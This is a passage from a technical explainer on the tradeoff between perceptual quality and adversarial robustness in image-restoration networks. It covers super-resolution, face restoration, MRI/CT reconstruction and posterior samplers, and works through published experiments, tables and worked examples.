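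The abstract also states that the constant "must grow to infinity" as a method approaches perfection. This holds for measurements that vary continuously, as the theorem assumes. If every pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, two different measurements are at least 1 apart, and two grey patches of 128 by 128 pixels are at most 255 × 128 = 32,640 apart. For such measurements, no method has a constant above 32,640, and the joint perceptual index of a deterministic method cannot reach zero. This limit on the constant is so high that it hardly weakens the practical conclusion.

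Both numbers in the bound, L and W, also depend on units. If we divide all measurements by 10 and leave the images unchanged, the Lipschitz constant L of every estimator rises tenfold. W also changes, because it adds up differences in images and in measurements. Values of L and W from different studies are comparable only if the studies scale images and measurements the same way.

Step 7 uses the premise that the estimator is deterministic, meaning that each measurement has only one output. The theorem therefore does not cover a method that draws its output at random. Fixing the method's random numbers turns it into a deterministic function, and *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues, 2026) does this to measure sensitivity. The theorem applies to that function, but the function's W can be large even when the W of the full random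 method is close to zero.

### Consistency when the measurement contains noise

For noisy degradations, the previous section defined a restoration method as consistent if the measurement has the same distribution given the restored signal as given the original. The Bayes-rule proof relies only on this property of consistency, so it also applies here, and a method with perfect consistency and perfect perceptual quality must still be a posterior sampler.

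Subtracting a denoiser's output from the measurement leaves a residual, which is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. Ohayon and colleagues show that when the degradation only adds independent noise, an estimator is perfectly consistent exactly when this residual has the same distribution as the real noise and is independent of the output. In the earlier example, where the original X and the noise N are both standard normal and Y = X + N, three estimators compare as follows.

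| Estimator | Standard deviation of the output | Standard deviation of the residual | Correlation between output and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y/2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Y/√2 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Posterior sampler | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The true values are 1, 1 and 0. Both deterministic estimators split the measurement in fixed proportions, so a large output always comes with a large residual.

Whether a denoiser should meet this standard depends on its purpose. A residual that resembles the image is a common warning sign that the denoiser may have removed part of the picture or left in some of the noise. But someone who only wants an image close to the original has no direct use for a residual with the right distribution and can use Y/2. For noisy measurements, the theorem matters mainly because conditional GANs are trained to make W small.

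### A denoiser that learned to zigzag

Ohayon and colleagues trained deterministic denoisers on this same example. Each was a seven-layer network, 16 units wide, trained as a conditional GAN on 100,000 pairs. They also penalized the squared difference between the outputs for Y and for Y plus a little random noise, and varied the penalty's weight across networks.

With a low weight or none, the output zigzagged as the measurement increased, because the network was imitating the posterior. For a measurement y, the plausible originals are centred on y/2 with a standard deviation of 0.71. A deterministic network can return only one of them for y, but it can return others for measurements very close to y. Its output therefore has to swing between about y/2 − 0.71 and y/2 + 0.71 while y hardly changes. If it rises from the lower value to the higher over an interval of length 0.1, its average slope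 there is about 14.

For each network, Ohayon and colleagues estimated W from 10,000 sampled pairs and measured how much the network magnified random perturbations on average. A heavier penalty gave a smoother curve, a lower magnification and a larger W. They describe the magnification as inversely proportional to W, which agrees with the stronger form of the bound. This is weak evidence for the exact rate, because they measured average magnification and the theorem concerns the largest. The experiment does show that ordinary training produces the zigzag even in a problem with one input and one output, where many gentler solutions with perfect perceptual quality or low error exist.

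### Why Y/√2 escapes the theorem

Y/√2 is one of those gentler solutions, and it has the smallest Lipschitz constant of any deterministic estimator with perfect perceptual quality. This follows from a result by Salmona and colleagues that, in one dimension, no function that turns a normal distribution into a given target distribution has a smaller constant than the increasing one.

The theorem allows Y/√2 because its joint perceptual index is far from zero. On a graph of signal against measurement, the true pairs form an oval cloud, while the restored pairs lie on a straight line through it. The version of the index that averages squared distances is 0.64 for Y/√2. Changing the slope barely lowers it, since every estimator of the form aY has an index of at least 0.62.

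In this example we can calculate the lower bound on L explicitly. Take the originals more than 0.85 above y/2 as one set and those more than 0.85 below as the other. They are β = 1.7 apart and each has a posterior probability of about 11.5 per cent, so the stronger version of the theorem becomes

L ≥ 0.20/W − 1.

At W = 0.64 the right-hand side is negative, so the bound does not restrict Y/√2. An estimator with an index of 0.01 would need a constant of at least 19.

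Ohayon and colleagues point out another cost of Y/√2. Its error depends on the measurement, with an expected squared error of

0.5 + 0.043y²

for a given y. A posterior sampler's expected squared error is 1 for every measurement. Y/√2 is better on average, at 0.59, but worse when y is above 3.4 or below −3.4, which happens in about 1.6 per cent of cases. It gains accuracy on common measurements by doing worse on rare ones.

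*Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* introduces a method for approximating the equivalent of Y/√2 in real images, the estimator with the lowest error that perfect perceptual quality allows. One network first predicts the posterior mean, which tends to look too smooth. A second network then moves the prediction in many small steps towards the distribution of natural images. It is trained to predict the direction of the straight line from each smooth prediction to the true image. Ohayon and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this procedure gives exactly Y/√2 in the normal example.

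The constant may not be as low for photographs as it is in that example. When the smooth predictions occupy fewer dimensions than the natural images, the dimension argument of the previous section applies to a deterministic map from one to the other, and perceptual quality alone requires a large constant. The method adds random noise to the smooth prediction for a closely related reason, since learning a deterministic map between such distributions leads to singularities. The noise slightly increases the error, so the method uses only a small amount.

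## Measured sensitivity of image restoration networks

Researchers measure how sensitive trained networks are by attacking them and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. Each ratio is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. They rely on measurement because nobody knows the tradeoff theorem's constants for real images, so the theorem gives no figure for photographs.

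### The first attacks on super-resolution

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) adapted the iterative sign attack of Kurakin and colleagues to eight 4× super-resolution networks in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*. The attack alters the input over 50 rounds, in steps of a fiftieth of the budget, to move the network's output away from its output for the clean image. They tested budgets from 1 to 32 grey levels on three standard collections of 5, 14 and 100 photographs, using the networks as their designers had released them.

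On the smallest collection, the attack with a budget of 8 grey levels changed the EDSR network's input by about 2.2 grey levels per pixel and its output by about 36 (root-mean-square values, converted from the decibels in the paper). The perturbation grew by a factor of 16 per pixel, and by a factor of about 66 in Euclidean length because the output has 16 times as many pixels.

The next table shows the changes in the output for the 100 photographs at the same budget.

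| Network | Parameters (millions) | Trained with a GAN | Output change per pixel (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARN-M | 0.3 | no | 12 |
| CARN | 1.1 | no | 27 |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | no | 28 |
| EDSR | 43.1 | no | 40 |
| RCAN | 15.6 | no | 41 |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | yes | 45 |
| RRDB | 16.7 | no | 48 |
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | yes | 85 |

Bicubic interpolation, a classical formula that computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, did not magnify the perturbation per pixel in this way, but it produces blurrier enlargements.

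The last two rows give the most informative comparison. ESRGAN and RRDB have exactly the same structure, but ESRGAN was trained with a GAN to make its outputs look natural, and its outputs changed almost twice as much. Choi and colleagues conclude that networks trained with GANs are more vulnerable because they turn small perturbations into sharp textures. The results for 4PP-EUSR, their other GAN-trained network, support this less clearly, since its outputs changed slightly less than RRDB's, although it is also much smaller. Small networks tended to be less sensitive, but EDSR, the largest, was in the middle of the table. The effect of size is hard to separate from that of quality, because larger networks usually restore more detail.

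Perturbations also transferred between networks. Those made for the other seven networks changed ESRGAN's output by 29 to 45 grey levels per pixel, about as much as most of those networks' own outputs changed under attacks designed for them. ESRGAN's instability is therefore not confined to a few directions that only a search on ESRGAN would find. Choi and colleagues found single perturbations that each damaged the restorations of a whole collection of photographs. When they perturbed only the centre of an image, the damage spread outward, most noticeably for ESRGAN and RRDB.

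Two simple defences made EDSR less sensitive to the attack. Shrinking the attacked image by one pixel and resizing it back reduced the output change from 40 to about 14 grey levels. Averaging the restorations of flipped and rotated copies reduced it to 17. Both tests used perturbations made for the undefended network, so an attacker who knew about the defence might cause a larger change.

At this budget, ESRGAN's restorations visibly deteriorated everywhere, and the other networks produced patterns resembling fingerprints. These outputs are clearly bad restorations, whereas the tradeoff theorem also covers large changes from one good restoration to another.

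### A test of the tradeoff on fourteen networks

Ohayon and colleagues therefore used a much smaller budget in their own experiment, in order to stay close to measurements that could really occur. They tested fourteen deterministic networks for 4× super-resolution on the 100 test images of DIV2K, a collection of high-quality photographs. Three degradations produced the small images: ordinary bicubic shrinking and two harsher processes taken from public super-resolution challenges. For each network and degradation, they measured sensitivity and quality as follows:

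1. Restore each small image.
2. Attack it with the method of Choi and colleagues, allowing each pixel to change by at most one grey level.
3. Divide the size of the change in the output by the size of the change in the input, and average this ratio over all the images.
4. Estimate the joint perceptual index with a score called Joint-FID, described below, and plot the ratio against its square root.

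The average ratio cannot exceed the largest one, so it is also a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. It also shows whether a network is sensitive at many images or only at one. In all three plots, networks with a better Joint-FID tended to have higher ratios. The highest ratios were roughly 20 and 10 for the two challenge degradations and 60 for bicubic shrinking.

Ohayon and colleagues give an example of one of the challenge degradations. The table lists six networks from best to worst Joint-FID, again with decibels converted to grey levels.

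| Network | Similarity of clean and attacked outputs (decibels) | Output change per pixel (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| SwinIR-GAN | 22.76 | 18.6 |
| RealESRGAN | 20.31 | 24.6 |
| BSRGAN | 28.04 | 10.1 |
| SwinIR-PSNR | 31.71 | 6.6 |
| BSRNet | 31.65 | 6.7 |
| SRResCGAN | 40.75 | 2.3 |

SwinIR-GAN and SwinIR-PSNR share a design, as do BSRGAN and BSRNet. In both pairs, the version trained with a GAN has the better Joint-FID and is more sensitive, by a factor of 2.8 for SwinIR and 1.5 for BSRGAN. SRResCGAN was also trained with a GAN, but it is the least sensitive of the six networks and has the worst Joint-FID. These results fit the theorem, in which the relevant factor is the quality a network reaches rather than how it was trained.

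### Whether copying pixels scores 4 or 1

The ratios are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured length. Ohayon and colleagues' formula uses plain Euclidean norms. Under that formula, copying each pixel into a four-by-four block has a ratio of 4, so a ratio of 10 would be only 2.5 times that of copying. But they also say that if the input pixels change by one grey level on average, the output pixels change by as many grey levels as the ratio. That is true only if each length is first divided by the square root of the number of pixels in its image, and copying then has a ratio of 1.

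The second reading fits the published figures better. In the example above, no input pixel changed by more than one grey level, yet SwinIR-GAN's output changed by 18.6 and RealESRGAN's by 24.6. Plain Euclidean norms would give ratios of at least 74 and 98, but the main plot for the same degradation includes both networks and its scale ends a little above 20. If the ratios are per pixel, they must be multiplied by 4 for comparison with the Lipschitz constants elsewhere in this text, which raises the highest average from 60 to 240.

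### Networks missing from the main plots

Ohayon and colleagues left five of the fourteen networks out of the main plots for each challenge degradation, and four for bicubic shrinking, because those networks were too far from the tradeoff. An appendix shows all fourteen. There, the scale for one challenge degradation runs to 70 instead of 20, so at least one omitted network was more than three times as sensitive as any in the main plot.

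A very sensitive network with poor quality doesn't contradict the theorem, which only implies that high quality requires a large Lipschitz constant. The results omit ESRGAN and RRDB for both challenge degradations but include them for bicubic shrinking, which they were probably designed for. Leaving such networks out makes the relationship between sensitivity and quality look tidier than it is. A user who picks a network at random may get high sensitivity without high quality.

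The experiment provides evidence that the predicted trend is already visible at the quality existing networks reach. No result could have refuted the theorem, because the theorem's constants could be tiny for photographs.

### What Joint-FID leaves out

Joint-FID builds on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for generated images. The image classifier Inception-v3 turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its visual features. FID fits one normal distribution to the lists from real images and another to the lists from generated images, then takes the squared Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. For the joint version, Ohayon and colleagues cut the images into 46,500 pairs of matching patches, one from the small image and one from the large. They combined each pair's features into one list, then compared true pairs with restored pairs.

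Since a normal distribution is fixed by its averages and covariances, the score cannot detect any other difference between the two sets of pairs. The denoising example from earlier sections, with a standard normal original and standard normal noise, shows how much this can miss. Consider the deterministic estimator

f(y) = 0.5y + 0.829 · (|y| − 1.128).

The estimator's outputs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 1 with the measurement, like the originals. A Fréchet distance computed directly on these pairs is therefore zero, which would suggest perfect joint quality. Yet the restored pairs all lie on a bent line. The estimator's Lipschitz constant is only 1.33, so by the bound from the previous section, its true joint perceptual index must be at least 0.08. The theorem therefore fails if we replace the Wasserstein distance with a Fréchet score. An exact match is unlikely with thousands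 of image features, but a low Joint-FID does not by itself prove that the true index is low.

Joint-FID has to reflect consistency as well as natural appearance. Ohayon and colleagues checked this by comparing it with the ordinary FID of the restored images alone. Networks with similar FIDs sometimes had different Joint-FIDs, which shows that the joint score contains some extra information, but the amount seems small. Judging by the scales of their plots for one challenge degradation, FID ranges from about 36 to 144, while the part that the joint score adds ranges only from about 6 to 20. Most of the variation in Joint-FID between networks therefore comes from ordinary perceptual quality.

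Joint-KID, a similar score that compares features without assuming normal distributions, failed the same check outright. Its values tracked ordinary perceptual quality so closely that Ohayon and colleagues call it an ineffective measure of joint quality. Joint versions of precision and recall passed, and both showed the same trend against sensitivity. The experiment gives good evidence that networks with more natural-looking outputs are more sensitive, but much weaker evidence about the role of consistency.

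### Steering a restored face

In a third experiment, Ohayon and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this sensitivity to change a decision. They took 1,000 photographs of faces, shrank each to 32 by 32 pixels and added noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels. GFPGAN, a deterministic face restoration network, enlarged these images to 512 by 512. A classifier then labelled each restored face "male" or "female".

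The attack ran for 100 rounds and could change each pixel of the small image by up to 16 grey levels. It followed the gradient back through both the classifier and GFPGAN to make the label "female" as probable as possible. The researchers counted the labels with a different classifier to reduce the chance that they were fooling only the first one. They also attacked RRDB, which they had retrained on GFPGAN's training data, a separate collection of faces. The retraining minimised the average absolute error (L1 error), which gives accurate but blurry restorations.

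| | GFPGAN | RRDB trained on L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "female" before the attack | 63.3% | 59.1% |
| Labelled "female" after the attack | 72.2% | 56.9% |
| Changed from "male" to "female" | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| Changed from "female" to "male" | 0.4% | 7.5% |

The share was 61.2 per cent among the original photographs. The attacked inputs looked almost the same as the clean ones, but GFPGAN added make-up and jewellery to some of its restorations.

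Ohayon and colleagues conclude from the totals that RRDB is robust to the attack, but the last two rows suggest a narrower conclusion. Labels changed for 12.8 per cent of the faces with RRDB, the L1 network, and 9.7 per cent with GFPGAN, so RRDB's labels were not more stable. However, the attacker could control the direction of the change only for GFPGAN. About a quarter of the GFPGAN faces first labelled "male" switched as intended, and almost none switched back. The researchers suspect that RRDB's changes came from faces the classifier was nearly undecided about. A control with random noise of the same size would show how many labels change without any attack.

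In a second version of the experiment, which aimed to make faces look older, the attack did affect RRDB. A separate age classifier put the average age of GFPGAN's restorations at 32.3 years before the attack and 38.8 after it. For RRDB, the average rose from 30.0 to 33.9, an increase 60 per cent as large as GFPGAN's.

### When a plausible output does harm

Whether a change to a restored image does harm depends partly on which details the measurement leaves undetermined. A face restored from a tiny, noisy picture may have added make-up and still be a good restoration, but a restoration is wrong if it changes a detail that the measurement determines. For example, Choi and colleagues perturbed a small photograph of a scorecard by up to 16 grey levels, and ESRGAN turned the number 87 into 89. All 20 people they asked read the restored number as 89. In a similar test on a video frame, 10 of 20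 people thought that a man's open eyes were closed. Both examples were hand-picked, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

If the measurement does not determine a detail, the network has to guess it even without an attack, and the attacked restoration may be just as likely to be right. An attacker can still do damage by making the network guess the same thing every time. Suppose each of 100 small images is equally likely to show a man or a woman. A network that guesses at random is right about 50 times and restores about 50 women. If an attacker makes it restore a woman every time, it is still right about 50 times, but anyone who counts the restored faces will conclude that all 100 images showed women.

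The face experiment seems closer to the scorecard. Ohayon and colleagues found that each classifier gave RRDB's restorations the same label as the original photographs in more than 90 per cent of cases. The small images therefore usually contained enough information to determine the label, and many of the changes in GFPGAN's labels were probably errors. However, the attack may have worked mainly on borderline faces, for which the measurement is less informative.

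The same sensitivity can help a user see how different the possible originals of a degraded image are. Ohayon and colleagues restored a face with GFPGAN, then searched for a slightly perturbed input whose restoration was as different as possible from the first. They repeated the search, each time looking for a restoration unlike all those already found. Five versions of one face could differ in hair texture or apparent gender, with no input pixel changed by more than 8 grey levels. The method shows some of the possible originals but not how probable they are, because it looks for extremes. Ohayon and colleagues present it only as a demonstration on a few faces.

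### The dispute over medical images

In medical imaging, a wrong detail can lead to a wrong diagnosis, and researchers disagree about how unstable the networks are. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six published networks, four for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and two for computed tomography (CT). They searched for a small perturbation of the original image that would most alter the network's reconstruction from the measurements. Almost invisible perturbations produced severe artefacts in several networks' reconstructions. The smallest perturbation made one network, Deep MRI, produce a false image that would be hard to recognise as false. A small heart symbol added to a brain scan gradually disappeared from the reconstructions of another network, AUTOMAP, as the perturbation grew.

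Two further tests have less to do with the Lipschitz constant. The first checked whether the networks would reproduce letters and card symbols added to the images. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost every symbol, and an MRI network called DAGAN blurred them. Deep MRI reproduced them all, although its training images contained none. The second test gave the networks more measurements than in training, and three of the five networks that allowed this produced worse images.

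Antun and colleagues observe that networks that were very stable in one of the first two tests tended to be very unstable in the other. Gottschling and colleagues' pair bound offers a partial explanation, since only an unstable network can reproduce a detail that barely affects the measurement.

Antun and colleagues also reconstructed the same perturbed data with classical methods based on sparsity, and the resulting images were not visibly affected. This shows that the perturbed measurements still contained enough information for a good image. But the researchers had searched for the worst perturbation for the network, and the classical methods may have different weaknesses.

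Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, made this their main objection and attacked both kinds of method. Their classical benchmark was total-variation minimisation. Among all images that agree with the measurement to within the noise level, it picks the one with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels. For some kinds of signal, its error provably stays below a constant times the noise level. To attack it, they wrote the steps of its optimisation as one long calculation and computed gradients through that. They gave the benchmark the exact size of each perturbation, which the networks did not have.

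Genzel and colleagues tested more than 25 networks, using over two years of GPU time, on tasks that included artificial signals, simulated CT and MRI, and real MRI scans from the fastMRI collection. For each perturbation size, the attack maximised the distance between the reconstruction and the true image. In every task, they found the networks at least as robust to these attacks as total variation. Worst-case perturbations did more damage than random noise of the same size to both the networks and total variation. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Heckel and colleagues, 2021) also found networks about as robust as classical methods.

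The two sets of measurements are compatible because they come from different networks. Antun and colleagues showed that several published networks were unstable, and Genzel and colleagues explicitly do not claim that every network is stable. Their broader conclusions are harder to reconcile, because Antun's team wrote that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods" for image reconstruction, while Genzel's team found that fairly standard training can avoid the instability.

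Genzel and colleagues suggest that a network's stability depends largely on noise in its training data. In their experiments, networks trained on noiseless measurements could become unstable at higher noise levels, and adding random noise during training was an effective remedy. They believe that the networks in the earlier study were trained without added noise. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP's training data included noise, yet it was one of the least stable networks they tested. The noise may have been too weak, or the network's design may have mattered more.

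The noise level may also explain part of the disagreement. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) accepts the theoretical evidence that networks often cannot be both highly accurate and stable even with very little noise, but argues that they can be very robust relative to the noise when noise levels are high. This fits the pair bound, which becomes weaker as the permitted error grows.

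Neither side of the dispute tests the tradeoff between perceptual quality and robustness. Genzel and colleagues trained their networks mainly to minimise squared error, which favours an average over the possible images, so the theorem gives no reason to expect large constants. Their stable networks are therefore not counterexamples to the theorem, but they do show that a network can be accurate and no less stable than a classical method if some blur is acceptable where the data are ambiguous. Ohayon and colleagues list MRI among the tasks on which they have not tested their tradeoff.

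### Newer networks and newer attacks

All the high-quality networks in the 2024 test used GAN training, which was then the leading way to build deterministic restorers. Ohayon and colleagues noted that other kinds might emerge, and one-step diffusion networks are now an obvious candidate. They can be made by distillation, in which a network is trained to produce in one step a result similar to what an ordinary diffusion model produces in many. *One Diffusion Step to Real-World Super-Resolution via Flow Trajectory Distillation* (2025) describes a one-step super-resolution network built from a text-to-image model with more than 12 billion parameters.

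If such a network uses no random numbers, or always the same ones, it is a deterministic estimator and the theorem applies to it. Its designers also aim for both properties that make the joint perceptual index small. *TEASR* (2026), which introduces a network that can run in one step or several, states that super-resolution of real photographs requires both fidelity and realism. Some distillation methods train the one-step network to match the distribution of real images. The theorem therefore predicts that the best one-step networks will have large Lipschitz constants, as the best GAN-trained ones do. This prediction appears to be untested, and without measurements we can't tell whether one-step networks are more or less sensitive than GFPGAN or SwinIR-GAN.

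More recent research studies attacks on other network designs and other kinds of threat. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (2025) targets networks that can enlarge an image by any factor. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) describes an attacker who trains the super-resolution network so that its outputs look normal but cause an image-recognition system to miss one kind of object. The attack worked most easily on SwinIR, with little visible loss of quality. A small Lipschitz constant would not prevent this attack, because it does not rely on perturbing the input.

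## Robustness of restoration methods that sample at random

A posterior sampler can return any of the plausible originals for a given measurement, so unlike a deterministic method, it does not have to jump from one to another when the measurement changes slightly. But its output also varies when the measurement stays the same, so its sensitivity must be defined differently.

### Comparing distributions instead of single outputs

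In the denoising example from earlier sections, where the original and the noise are both standard normal, two independent draws from the exact posterior sampler for the same measurement differ by a root-mean-square distance of 1. If a tester changes the measurement by 0.001 between draws and divides the output change by the input change, the ratio is around 1,000, almost entirely because of the sampler's randomness.

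In *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, Ohayon and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the two output distributions. They define the sensitivity at a measurement y as the largest value of

W₂²(outputs for y, outputs for y + δ)

over all perturbations δ of length at most ε. Here W₂ is the version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances. A deterministic method puts all its probability on one output, so W₂ is then the ordinary distance between two outputs, and the definition agrees with the usual one. The Lipschitz constant carries over in the same way. For a sampler, it is the smallest L for which the Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions never exceeds L‖δ‖.

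Nobody can calculate this distance exactly for images, but there is a simple upper bound. Write the sampler as G(y, z), where z stands for the random numbers it uses, often called the seed. Restore y and y + δ with the same seed, square the distance between the outputs, and average over many seeds. Matching outputs that share a seed is one way of moving the probability from the first distribution to the second. The Wasserstein distance uses the cheapest way, so

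W₂² ≤ average of ‖G(y, z) − G(y + δ, z)‖².

The bound can be far too high. Suppose a sampler returns sin(100y + z), where z is a random angle. Its outputs have the same distribution for every y, so its sensitivity is zero. With a fixed z, however, the output has a slope of up to 100, and changing y by about 0.031 can move it from −1 to 1.

The appropriate measure depends on whether the attacker can predict the seed. Ohayon and colleagues' same-seed measure uses one perturbation chosen to do damage on average over the seeds, so it suits an attacker who cannot predict them. If the software always uses the same seed and the attacker knows that seed, the attacker can tailor the perturbation to it and may do much more damage.

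### A perfect sampler with a constant of ½

In the denoising example, the exact posterior sampler is Y/2 + V, where V is noise with variance ½, drawn independently of Y. Changing the measurement from y to y + δ shifts every point of the output distribution by δ/2 and leaves its shape unchanged. No other way of moving one distribution onto the other has a smaller average distance, because the means differ by δ/2, so the sampler's Lipschitz constant is exactly ½.

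The method's joint perceptual index is zero, so it achieves perfect perceptual quality and perfect consistency while halving every perturbation. By contrast, a deterministic estimator with an index of 0.01 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 19, as we saw earlier.

The same-seed bound is also exact here, since y/2 + v is a line with slope ½ for any fixed v and so moves by δ/2. Each such line alone has a joint perceptual index of at least 0.62. The estimator reproduces the posterior only when v is drawn afresh each time.

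### When the posterior itself changes quickly

A perfect sampler has exactly the sensitivity of the posterior. If the posterior changes sharply with the measurement, the sampler does too.

In another earlier example, the original is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The posterior probability of 1 is then 1/(1 + e^(−200y)), which is 50 per cent at y = 0 and 88 per cent at y = 0.01. This change in the measurement moves 38 per cent of the probability from −1 to 1, a distance of 2, so the average-distance version of the Wasserstein distance is 0.76. For even smaller changes near zero, the magnification approaches 100, which is also the steepest slope of the posterior mean, tanh(100y), so sampling is no more stable than using the posterior mean here.

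The Lipschitz constant also depends on the version of the Wasserstein distance. Under W₂, changing y from 0 to one millionth moves the posterior by 0.014, a ratio of 14,000, and the ratio grows without limit as the change shrinks. A posterior with separate groups of originals can therefore have a finite constant under the average distance but not under W₂. The constants in the rest of this section use the average distance.

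Ohayon and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for samplers holds only if a small change in the measurement does not greatly change the posterior, which they assume for natural images without testing it. They also expect the posterior mean and the most probable original to be stable in this case. The mean is stable, because it cannot move further than the average distance the probability moves, but the most probable original need not be. Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023), in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, illustrate this with originals that form separate clusters. When the measurement crosses zero, the posterior hardly changes, but its highest peak switches from one side to the other. With originals of 1 and −1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the posterior has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, yet the most probable original jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

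### What theory guarantees about the posterior

Statisticians studied the stability of posteriors long before anyone attacked a restoration network. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved that under mild conditions the posterior has a finite Lipschitz constant on every bounded set of measurements. The main conditions, which Gaussian noise usually meets, are that the measurement noise has a bounded probability density and that the log-probability of a measurement changes at a limited rate.

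Sprungk's proof gives an explicit upper bound on the constant,

2 · s · m / Z².

Here s is the spread of the originals and m is the typical rate at which their log-probabilities change with the measurement. Each original is scored by how well it explains the measurement, with 1 for a perfect fit, and Z is the average score. An accurate measurement rules out most originals, so Z is small and the bound is large. The table compares the bound with exact constants for measurements near zero.

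| Standard deviation of the noise | Normal originals: exact constant | Normal originals: upper bound | Originals of 1 and −1: exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 20,200 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 200 million | 10,000 |

Sprungk describes his results as mainly qualitative, and the table supports this. The bound proves that the constant is finite but gives almost no information about its size. He also concludes that posteriors tend to become more sensitive as they become more concentrated. When only the measurement changes, this depends on how the originals are distributed. If they form separate groups, accurate measurements make the posterior switch abruptly from one group to the other, but if they are normally distributed, the constant never exceeds 1.

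The requirement of noise excludes plain shrinking and noiseless inpainting (filling in a missing part of an image). Without noise, the posterior can jump. Suppose an original consists of two numbers and we measure only the first. The second lies between 0 and 1 when the first is negative, and between 2 and 3 when it is positive. The range of plausible values for the second number then shifts by 2 as the measurement crosses zero, so a perfect sampler has no finite Lipschitz constant. Nobody has shown how often such jumps occur with photographs.

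### From the posterior to a trained sampler

A trained network only approximates the posterior, and training reduces its average error over all measurements. Altekrüger and colleagues asked what a small average implies for one particular measurement. Let the error be the Wasserstein distance between the network's output distribution and the true posterior, let its average be ε, and let n be the number of measured values. Their argument runs as follows:

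1. Let a be the probability density at the chosen measurement, and assume that the density changes only gradually. It is then at least a/2 everywhere within some small distance r.
2. The measurements within r therefore have a total probability of at least S · rⁿ · a/2, where S is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.
3. If the error were above 2ε/(S · rⁿ · a) at all of them, the overall average would exceed ε. At least one nearby measurement must have a smaller error.
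4. Between that measurement and the chosen one, the error changes by at most (L + C) · r. Here C is the Lipschitz constant of the posterior, and L bounds how fast the network's output changes with the measurement for any seed.

Choosing the best r gives an error proportional to ε^(1/(n+1)). An attack that changes the measurement by at most B adds at most C · B to the error. If training were perfect, an attacker could therefore exploit only the sensitivity of the posterior.

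Halving this guaranteed error requires an average error four times smaller for a single measured number, and 2¹⁰²⁵ times smaller, a factor with 309 digits, for the 1,024 pixels of a small grey patch. Altekrüger and colleagues acknowledge that the bound describes the worst case and is not always practical. It also assumes a limit on L, so part of the robustness claimed in the title is assumed. The guarantee disappears for measurements with almost no probability, and a perturbation may produce such a measurement. Altekrüger and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues (2022), who found that one kind of sampler, the conditional normalising flow, was unstable on measurements unlike its training data.

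If a sampler approximates the posterior well, a small perturbation can move its distribution only a short distance. Suppose the distribution is within 0.01 of the posterior at every measurement, and the posterior's Lipschitz constant is ½. A perturbation of length d can then move the sampler's distribution by at most d/2 + 0.02. For d = 0.001, the movement can be up to 20.5 times the length of the perturbation, so even an excellent sampler can be very sensitive to tiny perturbations. The total movement is still at most 0.0205, whereas the output of a deterministic method with a similarly low joint perceptual index has to jump the whole distance between two plausible originals.

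### Four networks that fill in faces

Ohayon and colleagues tested the advantage of sampling on celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They hid the top three-quarters of each picture and trained networks to fill them in from the bottom quarter. They then pasted the original bottom quarter into every output, which made all the networks exactly consistent.

The four networks had the same design and GAN training. Two received random numbers as an extra input, and the other two received zeros instead. The researchers trained one network of each kind with a robustness penalty. For each picture, a five-step search looked for the perturbation that changed the output most under the same seed. For the stochastic network, the change was averaged over ten seeds. The penalty was proportional to the squared change. The perturbations could change the visible pixels by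 up to about 6 grey levels (root mean square).

The table's last row converts the paper's decibels to grey levels. Lower is better for FID, the score for natural appearance described earlier, and higher is better for precision and recall.

| | Deterministic | Deterministic, penalised | Stochastic | Stochastic, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 14.37 | 39.09 | 14.10 | 19.27 |
| Precision | 0.670 | 0.533 | 0.670 | 0.634 |
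| Recall | 0.382 | 0.022 | 0.388 | 0.268 |
| Variation between outputs for one input (standard deviation per pixel) | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.105 |
| Output change under attack (grey levels) | 170 | 17 | 115 | 13 |

The penalty made both kinds of network much less sensitive, but it harmed the deterministic network's outputs far more. That network's FID almost tripled and its recall fell by 94 per cent. Its outputs still looked fairly natural, but they covered only a small part of the range of real faces. The stochastic network's FID rose by 37 per cent and its recall fell by 31 per cent, so the abstract understates the loss when it says that the penalty "hardly influences" the quality of stochastic models. Even so, the penalised stochastic network beat the penalised deterministic one on every measure in the table.

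A robustness penalty can be expected to reduce quality somewhat, even for a sampler. In the denoising example, the exact sampler has a slope of ½, and penalizing any change in the output would push the slope below that, towards a sampler that ignores the measurement. The penalty is harmless only as long as it removes sensitivity that the posterior does not have.

The attack changes the outputs of the unpenalised networks greatly. A change of 170 grey levels is two-thirds of the range from black to white, and probably more than the typical difference between two portraits. The attack therefore seems to have ruined many of these outputs instead of replacing one believable face with another.

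The evaluation attacked the penalised networks with the same kind of short search used in training, so a longer attack might have found larger changes. Ohayon and colleagues report only one penalty weight for this task, so the table does not show how quality and sensitivity trade off as the weight varies.

### Why the unpenalised sampler collapsed

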